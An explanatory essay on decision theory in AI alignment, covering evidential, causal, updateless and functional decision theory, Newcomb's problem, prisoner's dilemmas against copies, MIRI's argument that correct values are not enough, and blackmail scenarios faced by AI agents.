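# Flawed decision procedures in AI agents that have correct values

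## Values, beliefs and decision procedures

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of some goal. Much of the research on making such systems safe is about how to write down, or train into a machine, what people actually want. A smaller body of work is about how an agent chooses actions once it has a goal. Most of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, and from writers around it. In their view, an agent could have exactly the right goals and still do great harm because its method of choosing actions is flawed.

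The view depends on dividing an agent into three parts. An agent's *values* are what it ultimately cares about. Theorists usually write them as a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Its *beliefs* are its picture of the world, typically a set of probabilities. Its *decision procedure* is the process it uses to choose an action based on those values and beliefs. A *decision theory* is a more abstract, general account of which option is best given the values and beliefs. A decision procedure may follow such a theory exactly, approximate it, or do neither. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make much the same division and point out that people can still disagree about which decision procedure is correct when the beliefs and objectives are fixed.

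MIRI organised its research programme around the distinction between making an agent reliably pursue its goals and specifying good goals. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) draw this distinction in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* and put decision theory under the first challenge, so even perfectly specified goals would leave the problems of decision theory unsolved.

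An agent's values, beliefs and decision procedure need not exist as separate pieces of code. Nobody can point to lines of code in a trained neural network that hold its decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, expect agents that only approximate a theory to share the strengths and weaknesses of agents that follow it exactly. That seems reasonable for a program written to calculate expected utilities, but whether it holds for a trained network is an empirical question.

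### What "maximise expected utility" leaves open

The textbook answer to how an agent should choose is short. For each available action, take every possible outcome, multiply its utility by the probability of that outcome if the agent acts that way, and add up the results. Then take the action with the highest total:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, U is the utility function, and the sum runs over the outcomes *o*.

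The "if" in that formula matters because the probability of an outcome can depend on what the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat the result as fixed whatever he does. Suppose passing is worth 10 to him, the effort of studying is worth −1, and he passes with probability 0.8 if he studies and 0.3 if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 8 − 1 = 7, and not studying has an expected utility of 3.

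His case is easy because everyone knows how studying relates to exam results. In general, though, the agent needs some way to get P(o if a). Its values do not supply this probability, and its beliefs about how the world actually is do not quite supply it either, because the formula requires it for every option and the agent will take only one.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the problem with a deterministic program in a deterministic world. Given its code and its input, the program will produce exactly one output, so every other option on its list will never happen. To compare the options, the program needs a counterfactual for each one, meaning the situation that would hold if it took that option. Until someone specifies how to construct these counterfactuals, including which facts to change along with the action and which to leave alone, "the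 action with the highest expected utility" does not identify any action. Soares and Fallenstein note that this difficulty arises however one encodes the program's preferences, so a better account of those preferences does not help.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an arrow for "if" in the general formula, and treat rival decision theories as different interpretations of that arrow. They take this framing from the philosopher James Joyce, who argued in 1999 that these theories agree about how to value prospects but disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should assess its actions. If Joyce is right, two agents could have the same values and the same beliefs about the facts and still act differently.

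### Evidential and causal decision theory

Probability theory has a ready-made reading of "if", the conditional probability: how likely the outcome is, given that the agent acts this way. Putting that into the formula gives *evidential decision theory* (EDT):

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

An EDT agent chooses the act that would be the best news. For each available act, it imagines learning that it has performed the act, updates all its beliefs about the world accordingly, and judges how good it then expects the world to be. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published the classic statement of the theory in 1965.

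Many philosophers object that one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it has no effect on the next toss. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that involves a choice. An agent may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picks up the $1, she probably has a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she *were* to take the $1 in her actual circumstances, she would end up with $99 less than if she had taken the $100.

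*Causal decision theory* (CDT) counts only what the act brings about:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who worked out how to calculate the effects of an intervention. His method represents the world as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects and a single node for the agent's act. It removes every arrow that leads into the act, sets the act to *a*, and recalculates the probabilities of everything the act affects, directly or indirectly. All other probabilities stay the same. CDT is older than this notation. Robert Stalnaker proposed the idea in a letter to fellow philosopher David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published it in 1978, distinguishing it from the evidential theory.

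EDT's formula uses probabilities conditional on each act, and a conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. An EDT agent that is certain what it will do therefore cannot evaluate the alternatives, so it does what it was certain it would do. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the agent is slightly uncertain about its own choice. CDT needs a graph in which the act is a single node. But a real machine's act results from many transistors, and Soares and Fallenstein complain that nobody has shown how to draw the node's boundary. Despite these problems, the two formulas remain standard. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, starts from them and reports that decades of debate have produced no consensus on which theory is right.

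The two formulas usually give the same answer. Studying is good evidence that the student will pass because it helps him pass, so both formulas favor studying. They can give different answers only when an act is evidence about something it does not cause. Such choices are called *Newcomb-like problems*, after Newcomb's problem, which started the literature.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The predictor can no longer change the contents. The agent knows all this, and also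 knows that the predictor is right 90% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent that cares only about money calculates the expected payoff of each act using probabilities conditional on that act. Given that it takes one box, there is a 90% chance that the million is there, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Given that it takes both, the chance is only 10%, so the expected payoff is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

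A CDT agent compares the options within each column. The predictor has already acted, and nothing the agent does now can change whether the million is in the box. Let *p* be the probability that it is there. Taking one box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The second figure is larger by $1,000 for every value of *p*, so the agent takes both. This argument has the same form as the student's argument against studying, but studying influences the exam result, while taking a box does not influence the prediction.

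Taking one box has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, not just at 90%, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. With the 99% predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the conditional expectations are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The CDT agent takes both boxes whatever the predictor's accuracy.

The two agents differ in how they use the causal graph, in which an agent's disposition causes both the prediction and the act. One agent conditions on the act, so taking one box is evidence of a one-boxing disposition, and therefore of a one-boxing prediction and a full box. The other, which follows CDT, intervenes on the act. This cuts the arrow from disposition to act, so the act gives no evidence about the prediction. Both agents want money, and they agree on how the boxes work and how good the predictor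 is. Yet over many rounds the first would average about $900,000 and the second about $101,000. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that gap counts against CDT.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Although predictors this accurate are rare, copies of programs are common. MacDermott and colleagues observe that people seldom meet exact copies of themselves, but other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or weights, so AI systems may often face such situations. The standard case is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, both players are the same deterministic program, both know this, and they cannot communicate. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff.

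| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A CDT agent assigns some probability *p* to its copy cooperating, and holds *p* fixed because its own act has no effect in the other room. Cooperating is worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same calculation and also defects, so each gets 1, although both would have got 2 by cooperating.

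An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice. If the two are certain to match, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. If the other player makes the same choice only 90% of the time, cooperating still has the higher conditional expectation, at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, compared with 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for defecting. The break-even point is a 75% match, much higher than in Newcomb's problem because there is less to gain from cooperation relative to the temptation to defect. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could be in this position with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict it 90% of the time.

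Lewis showed in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction. Philosophers agree on this but disagree about what a rational agent should do. Many causal decision theorists accept that a rational agent defects against its own copy, because they hold that the agent does better by defecting whatever the copy does.

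The payoffs in the table represent what each player wants *for itself*, but an agent with good values may also care about what the other player gets. If both copies cared only about the total, the outcomes would be worth 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating would then be better whatever the other copy did, so even a CDT agent would cooperate. This problem therefore doesn't arise between copies that want the same state of the world, but it still arises between copies that are each loyal to a different owner.

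### Policies, and two newer theories

So far, each agent has chosen an act based on what it already knows. It could instead choose a *policy*, a full plan that says what to do for each thing it might observe. The two approaches can differ when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. CDT and EDT agents that see the million already know it is there, so they take both boxes to get the extra $1,000. But before the agent has seen anything, if the predictor is 90% accurate, the policy of always taking both boxes has an expected payoff of $101,000. The policy of taking one box if the million is there and both if it is not has an expected payoff of 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100. Following this better policy means giving up $1,000 in plain view when the million is there.

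*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) builds on this idea. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed it on the discussion site LessWrong on 13 August 2009, in a post that did not yet use the name (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of decision theory*). *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) describes a program with source code S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output. The program compares what would follow from S returning each possible output on X. A different output from S would also change the output of anything that runs S on that input, and of any other program that always gives the same answers as S, including one inside a predictor. The agent still counts the possible worlds that X rules out, because its output may matter in a world where someone is only working out what it *would* do on seeing X.

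Dai's first version chose an output for the one input received. That falls short when, say, two copies see different numbers and earn a reward only if their answers differ, and in February 2010 Dai revised the theory to choose the whole plan at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the revised version compactly. Before any input arrives, the agent scores every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs:

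EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of the world, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements the mapping *f*. The agent finds the mapping with the highest score and responds to each input with the output that mapping assigns to it.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the version that its proponents wrote up for philosophers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares posted it in October 2017, drawing on Dai, on Yudkowsky's own earlier "timeless" theory and on work by philosophers such as Wolfgang Spohn and David Gauthier. An FDT agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the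 other, and nobody would sensibly imagine one of the answers changing alone. In the formula, FDT keeps CDT's "do" and moves it from the physical act to the output of the algorithm, a node that lies upstream of the act, the copy's act and the prediction:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(algorithm outputs a)) × U(o)

The FDT agent takes one box and cooperates with its copy, as an EDT agent does, but for a different reason. A third problem, the smoking lesion, shows the difference. In this hypothetical world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke because the lesion, unlike a predictor, involves no model of the agent's decision. FDT still lacks a general way to evaluate *logical counterfactuals*, which concern what else would differ if a fixed algorithm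 gave an output it does not give.

UDT and FDT belong to one family, the *logical decision theories*. The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* puts their common principle in a sentence: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." The family combines two ideas, choosing policies and treating every instance of an algorithm as one, and an agent can adopt the first without the second. MacDermott and colleagues include such a hybrid, an updateless form of CDT, when they compare what the theories prescribe:

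| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with glass boxes | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The hybrid does well against predictors because the agent's policy helps cause the prediction. It still defects against a copy of itself, because the agent's policy does not cause the copy's policy.

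## The argument that correct values are not enough

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein made the case that good values are not enough in two MIRI papers from 2014, the research agenda and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. In the second paper, Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the builders of a decision-making system have to make sure that it has the right preferences and also that it has a satisfactory way of working out what each action would lead to. They did not number their steps, but the argument needs five premises:

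1. An agent's values do not settle which decision procedure it uses.
2. The best-known procedures, EDT and CDT, recommend acts that are bad by the agent's own values in situations that theorists can identify, such as some kinds of blackmail.
3. A powerful AI would meet such situations.
4. It would not reliably repair its own procedure.
5. Some of the resulting errors would be vast and irreversible.

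If all five are true, an AI could want exactly what it should want and still do enormous damage.

The first premise is conceptual, but the others depend on assumptions that could be false. The claim that EDT and CDT recommend bad acts requires a standard for judging acts that does not assume a rival theory. A powerful AI will meet the troublesome situations only if others can copy it, or predict it well enough to act on their predictions. Its procedure will stay flawed only if the changes that procedure recommends leave part of the flaw in place. The errors will be vast and irreversible only if single decisions carry enormous stakes and nobody can undo them.

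### Why not just test the system?

In the research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein use *highly reliable agent designs* to mean designs that reason well and behave as intended even in situations the programmers never envisioned. Decision theory is one of four topics under that heading. The others are how an agent can model a world that includes it, how it can reason about facts it has not yet worked out, and how it can reason about successors smarter than itself.

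Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that few people were working on, that looked open to progress, that mattered for safety in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to AI systems. An AI system that was good at engineering could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor at first, because almost any goal gives it a reason to see better. But people who had no probability theory could hardly ask a machine for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", because they would not understand what they were asking for. Soares and Fallenstein think handing decision theory to AI systems now would carry a similar risk.

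Soares and Fallenstein argue against simply building the system and testing it, and cite an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. Bird and Layzell were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. They used a genetic algorithm, a search program that repeatedly varies and recombines its best designs so far. The algorithm instead found a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. It would not have found this design in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant to the task.

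Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even extensive testing is not enough for a system that may find strategies its programmers could not have imagined. That is a good reason to distrust tests in general, but the radio is not an example of a bad decision procedure, because the search did well by the measure it was given, in surroundings that nobody had thought about. Decision procedures are hard to test for another reason, which is that EDT and CDT agree about ordinary choices, so a test made up of ordinary choices cannot reveal the flaws of either. Testers need awkward cases to find those flaws. Theorists have described some, but testers cannot include cases that nobody has thought of.

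Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a formal account of ideal decision-making to come first, and they compare this with the history of computer chess. In an 1836 essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position in the way that each step of a calculation follows from the one before. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and search back through it for the best move. No computer could build the whole tree, but with this ideal in mind programmers know what their practical shortcuts are approximating.

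The equivalent for decisions in general would be a procedure that takes a description of an environment, an agent within it and a set of preferences, and finds the agent's best action. Nobody could run it either, but Soares and Fallenstein want it because engineers would otherwise rely on intuition to judge whether a practical method makes good decisions.

Not everyone expects to find an ideal of this kind. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collects the main objections. Daniel Dewey, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out in 2017 that researchers already have very similar theories, such as AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. These theories do not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gives reasons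 to expect the details of good reasoning to be "messy", in which case there may be no neat theory to find. The comparison with chess may make an ideal seem easier to find than it is, since chess has fixed rules and everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

Soares and Fallenstein admit that practice has often come before theory, and that people might build superintelligence using methods they do not understand. They think it unlikely that anyone could then align the result. But Rice and Manheim note that the theory will be irrelevant if it arrives after advanced AI does. Developers have since built very capable systems by training neural networks, without waiting for an ideal theory of decisions.

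### Can values and decision-making be separated?

Two agents with the same goal can choose differently in Newcomb's problem, which seems enough to establish that values do not determine the decision procedure. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* has an example with only one agent. A CDT agent that is about to be copied, and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, would bind itself to cooperate if it could. Once the copy exists, the same agent with the same preferences sees no reason to do so. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of preferences and a method of constructing counterfactuals an *optimization target*, which changes in this example even though the preferences stay the same.

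Some AI theorists object that values and decision-making cannot be separated so cleanly. In their view, saying that an agent values something means describing the role that thing plays in the agent's choices, so it makes little sense to hold the values fixed and replace the method of choosing. They would prefer a single theory of agents that covers values, decisions, beliefs and learning.

The objection has some force, because different combinations of values and procedure can produce the same behaviour. An agent that cooperates with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma could be an EDT agent that cares only about its own payoff, or a CDT agent that cares about the two players' total. An observer could tell these two apart by having the agent play against someone who decides by tossing a coin. The EDT agent would defect, because its choice would no longer be evidence about the other player's.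 The CDT agent would still cooperate, because cooperating adds 1 to the total whichever way the coin lands.

More observations do not always help to separate an agent's values from its decision procedure, though, if the agent can value anything. For example, a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem might value leaving the small box behind more than it values another $1,000. It would then take one box, just as an EDT agent would, and a critic could invent a similar preference to explain any other choice. Separating values from procedure requires the assumption that an agent's values are about outcomes, not about its own acts.

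Using the same trick to fix a CDT agent would make its values incorrect. Designers would keep CDT but make the agent prefer whatever acts a better procedure would choose, so it would care about things that people do not care about for their own sake. To specify those preferences, the designers would also need to know what the better procedure recommends.

If critics are right to reject the division between values and decision procedures, the warning still applies. "Correct values" would then have to include a correct way of choosing, so engineers who had taught a system only which outcomes are good would have left out part of its values. This may be the better description of a trained neural network. Training shapes its choices directly, and it may handle similar Newcomb-like problems differently, without following any single procedure.

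### Is it only a lack of capability?

Other researchers accept the division but see a poor decision theory as a problem of capability rather than alignment. By one common definition, an AI is aligned with a person if it is *trying* to do what that person wants. A devoted human assistant can misunderstand an instruction or make a foolish choice and still be devoted. By this definition, a well-meaning AI that gives in to a blackmailer has made a mistake but is still aligned.

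Whether a flawed decision procedure counts as a capability problem has practical consequences. Companies have strong reasons to make their systems more capable, so people who see the flaw as a capability problem tend to expect ordinary development to remove it. If so, safety researchers could spend their time on something else.

The reply is that a very capable agent can still have the flaw. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein write that causal reasoning seems powerful enough to support smarter-than-human systems, and that such systems could "systematically act in undesirable ways (even if otherwise aligned with human interests)". This is plausible because CDT and EDT fail only in particular kinds of situation. An agent can design a drug or write a large program without facing a choice that is evidence about something it does not cause. Practice at such tasks would make the agent better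 at them without fixing the flaw. Soares and Fallenstein also doubt that the agent would fully remove the flaw by itself.

However, the reply shows only that the flaw *could* last. If Newcomb-like problems are common, developers will see a flawed system keep losing and will have strong reason to fix it. The flaw may survive if such problems are rare, but then it will usually do little harm. The flaw is most dangerous if the problems are rare and the stakes are huge, or if the problems become common only once AI systems are too powerful for people to correct. The reply therefore depends heavily on the premise that some of the errors would be huge and irreversible.

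Soares and Fallenstein accept that decision theory can sound more like general AI research than safety research, and that an ideal theory might help people build intelligent systems of every kind. But they think it would help much more with building aligned ones. Rice and Manheim report that Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has argued several times that such research could speed up AI capabilities and leave less time for safety work. Dai gave this as a reason he had stopped working on decision theory.

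### A different reason to study the puzzles

Dai nevertheless listed AI safety among the uses of decision theory, writing in 2019 that it helps people understand failures "due to flawed decision procedures implemented in or by AI". Rice and Manheim class this as an *incidental utility* argument, which holds that the research is of some use without ranking it above other safety research. The argument is easy to defend but gives little reason to choose decision theory over other work. A reader of Dai's post *on the purposes of decision theory research* made a similar point, asking whether he had considered other open problems in AI safety that are also philosophical and might be directly useful if solved.

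In *Comment on decision theory*, Rob Bensinger gives another explanation for MIRI's interest. He says MIRI studied the puzzles because they show that people do not yet understand what good reasoning is or how it works, and not mainly because it worried that somebody would program CDT into an AI. He compares the situation to building a machine that reasons about probabilities without knowing any probability theory. Trial and error might succeed, as evolution did with human beings. But the builders would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising or how safe a design would be, or to find the root cause when something went wrong.

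He also quotes a more mathematical version from Soares, in which a function *f* takes an AI's next action and returns a number for how good the universe is if the AI takes that action. The AI's problem is to find an action that makes this number large. Nobody can calculate *f* in full, so the AI needs a way to reason about its outputs without working them all out. Someone also has to pick the right *f*, because CDT and EDT give different functions for the same universe and the same standard of goodness. An AI could therefore be excellent at finding large outputs and still be searching the wrong function.

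Bensinger treats the puzzles as evidence against current theories of choice, much as physicists treat anomalies as evidence against a theory. If the best formal accounts of choice go wrong in a simple, fully specified case, people are probably missing something about choice in general. This rationale does not require any AI to run CDT or to meet a predictor like Newcomb's, so it is harder to refute than the five premises, but it also predicts no particular disaster. It needs its own assumption that engineers must understand decision-making at this level before they can build advanced AI safely.

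*Embedded Agency* (2019), by MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, later described the whole programme in similar terms, as working out "what it even means to build a learning agent" that pursues realistic goals in a physical environment. Demski had said in 2018 that he did not think there was a true decision theory out in the world to find. He worked on these questions because he was still confused, and AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while he was.

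Rice and Manheim call this the *deconfusion* argument and report two replies to it. One is that machine learning safety research also clears up confusions, so puzzles about predictors and copies may not be the best place to look. In the other, the safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that there are too many steps between this kind of insight and a working system. Physicists' theories are exact enough for engineers to build many layers on top of them, but Shah expects MIRI's theories always to be too imprecise for that. Bensinger makes a more modest claim for these theories. He accepts that building an advanced AI will not look like decision theory, just as building a rocket does not look like discovering the law of gravity, but he thinks rocket engineers do far better because they know the law.

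## Blackmail and the agents that invite it

The argument's second premise is that EDT and CDT recommend acts that are bad by the agent's own values. Soares and Fallenstein support it with two cases in which a researcher tries to extract $100 million from an AI that trades on the stock market. An EDT agent pays in both cases, and a CDT agent pays in one. The agent that pays wants to keep its money and understands the situation, yet it ends up poorer than an agent that would have refused.

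### Threats, trades and warnings

In everyday English, blackmail usually means demanding money to keep a secret, but writers on AI and decision theory use the word for threats in general. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a threat as an announcement that the threatener will do something harmful to the target unless the target gives something up. The threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing it. For example, Alice tells Bob that if he doesn't leave the local market, she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business. If Bob refuses and Alice goes ahead, she has wasted her money and made Bob worse off.

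Once Bob has refused, then, Alice has no reason to carry out her threat. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, treats this as the threatener's central problem. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the threatener has to make it believable.

A warning lacks this feature. If Alice already planned to run the advertisements because they would bring her customers, she would only be telling Bob what was coming. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) uses a similar rule to classify messages between AI systems that negotiate on the road. "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further" counts as a threat. Saying that the talks may fail, or that failure would be bad for both sides, counts only if the speaker uses it as leverage.

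Telling a threat from a trade is harder. Stuart Armstrong, in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, considers four possible outcomes: nobody makes a threat (the default), the target surrenders, the target resists and the threatener punishes it, or the target resists and the threatener backs down. The situation is extortion if

- surrender is the best outcome for the threatener,
- surrender is worse for the target than the default,
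- punishing the target is worse for the threatener than backing down, and worse than the default, and
- punishment is worse for the target than the default.

A barista who won't hand over a coffee without payment is also making a demand. But the last condition isn't met, because a customer who walks away is no worse off than if the barista had never made the offer.

These conditions are clear once everyone agrees on the default, but people often disagree about it. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought the default allowed countries to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Armstrong also describes a photographer who catches an adulterous couple on film and sells them the pictures. This looks like blackmail, but if the couple wandered into a shot of something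 else, the photographer may just be charging them a fee for suppressing it.

Vladimir Nesov, in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, doubts that payoffs alone can determine whether a demand is blackmail. By the time an agent faces a demand, the default is no longer available, so it is unclear why the agent should compare its options with that default rather than with some other outcome that won't happen. Without a default, leaving someone's car intact looks like a generous gift. Nesov suspects that people just call a demand "blackmail" when they intuitively feel they shouldn't cooperate. If so, the advice never to give in to blackmail relies on intuition to identify it, and a machine may not share that intuition.

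An agent needs to distinguish blackmail from trade, because it cannot trade if it refuses every demand, and anyone can exploit it if it treats every demand as an offer. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of two players dividing a sum of money. A player who will not settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, while one who asks for $50 seems reasonable, but it is hard to say exactly what separates them. An AI that wanted to rewrite its preferences so that it never gave in to blackmail would therefore struggle to do so without losing the ability to make useful bargains, such as bribing some of its enemies to change sides.

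A commenter on Nesov's post offers a more promising test. People want a threatener to pick someone else, but they want a trader to pick them, so a reputation for refusing helps a target of threats but hurts a trading partner. This test fits most of the examples, but to apply it, an agent must ask what the other party would have done if the agent were known to refuse. A CDT agent does not ask this when it decides how to respond, because by then its response cannot affect whether the demand arrives. So the definition of blackmail already depends on which counterfactuals an agent should consider.

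### Paying for good news

In Evidential Blackmail, there are rumours about the chief executive of a company in which the AI has invested. The AI assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for complete honesty finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher also has the AI's source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a letter asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will not pay. The letter explains all this but does not say which is the case.

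Suppose the letter arrives. An EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying is better news, so it pays. A CDT agent reasons that the scandal has either happened or not, and that paying would cost $100 million without changing this, so it refuses.

The EDT agent's mistake, if it is one, shows up in a comparison of policies.

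| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays | letter comes, loses $100 million | no letter, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that refuses | no letter, loses nothing | letter comes, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The paying agent's expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. The refusing agent's is 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. The paying agent hands over $99.6 million on average, but both agents suffer scandals equally often. Its willingness to pay only changes when the letter arrives, which for the paying agent is when there is no scandal.

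Yudkowsky and Soares give a domestic version, which they call *XOR Blackmail* after "exclusive or", the logical term for exactly one of two statements being true. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, prefer this case to the smoking lesion as an objection to EDT, partly because EDT has a good answer to the lesion. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent that notices its own craving to smoke already has all the evidence about the lesion that smoking could provide, so an EDT agent can smoke. Self-knowledge does not help with the letter, because the sender's rule for posting it, not the homeowner's desires, links paying to the termites. An EDT agent pays even when it is nearly sure it will pay, and so nearly sure it has no termites, because refusing would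 be evidence that it has them.

Some supporters of EDT defend paying. Among agents that receive the letter in the stock market case, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million. If the researcher never makes a mistake, no agent has ever refused and then found that there was no scandal. On this view, the table of policies is no longer relevant once the agent has received the letter.

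EDT's supporters can also reply that the theory does not recommend *becoming* an agent that pays. Before any letter arrives, learning that it refuses would be far better news for an EDT agent than learning that it pays, so if it could choose its policy then, it would choose to refuse. If it knew about the researcher's scheme, it could send all the researcher's messages to its spam folder. This is a good answer to the charge that EDT agents are happy to be exploited. But EDT still recommends one thing before the letter and the opposite after it, so an agent that did not foresee the scheme, or could not bind itself, will pay. Whether EDT amounts to what Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news" remains in dispute, and Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* takes up that question for Newcomb's problem too.

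How worrying this is depends on how accurate the researcher must be for the blackmail to work. If a fallible researcher sends the letter to an agent that refuses to pay, either there is a scandal or the researcher misjudged the agent. If the researcher is right 90% of the time, a refusing agent gets the letter with probability 0.004 × 0.9 = 0.0036 because of a scandal and 0.996 × 0.1 = 0.0996 because of a misjudgement. A refusing agent that gets the letter therefore has only about a 3.5% chance of facing a scandal. Refusing costs about $5 million in expectation, which is less than the payment demanded, so even the EDT agent refuses. It would pay only if the researcher were right more than about 99.8% of the time.

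The termite version works with a much less accurate predictor because the demand is so small compared with the damage. An extra 0.1% chance of termites justifies paying $1,000. If termites are as unlikely as the scandal, an EDT agent will pay a predictor that is right only 55% of the time. Refusing is still the better policy, since it saves the $1,000 and leaves the risk of termites unchanged.

Yudkowsky objects to the name XOR Blackmail, and in his *termite dilemma* the sender adds that it did not put the termites there. He is right by any of the definitions above, since the sender threatens no harm. The case shows that people can exploit an EDT agent without being able to hurt it.

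### A virus for agents that pay

In Counterfactual Blackmail, the threat is real. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the AI within that time can stop it. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only when quite sure that the AI will pay.

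Suppose the AI learns that the virus has been released. If it uses CDT, it calculates that paying costs $100 million, refusing costs $150 million, and nothing it does now can undo the release, so it pays. An EDT agent also takes the release as given and pays. The researcher can predict this from the source code, and therefore releases the virus.

If an agent would refuse to pay, the researcher predicts this and doesn't release the virus, because releasing it would cost the researcher $150 million and bring in no payment. The agent therefore never has to choose whether to pay. Against a perfect predictor, a policy of paying costs the agent $100 million, while a policy of refusing costs it nothing. An agent that refuses would lose $150 million if the virus were released, but its policy prevents the release.

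Soares and Fallenstein observe that CDT itself recommends an agent that refuses to pay when it is used to choose in advance what kind of agent to build and send into this situation. The updateless form of CDT therefore refuses to pay, but it still pays in a variant called Retro Blackmail, in which the researcher bases the prediction on a copy of the agent's original source code.

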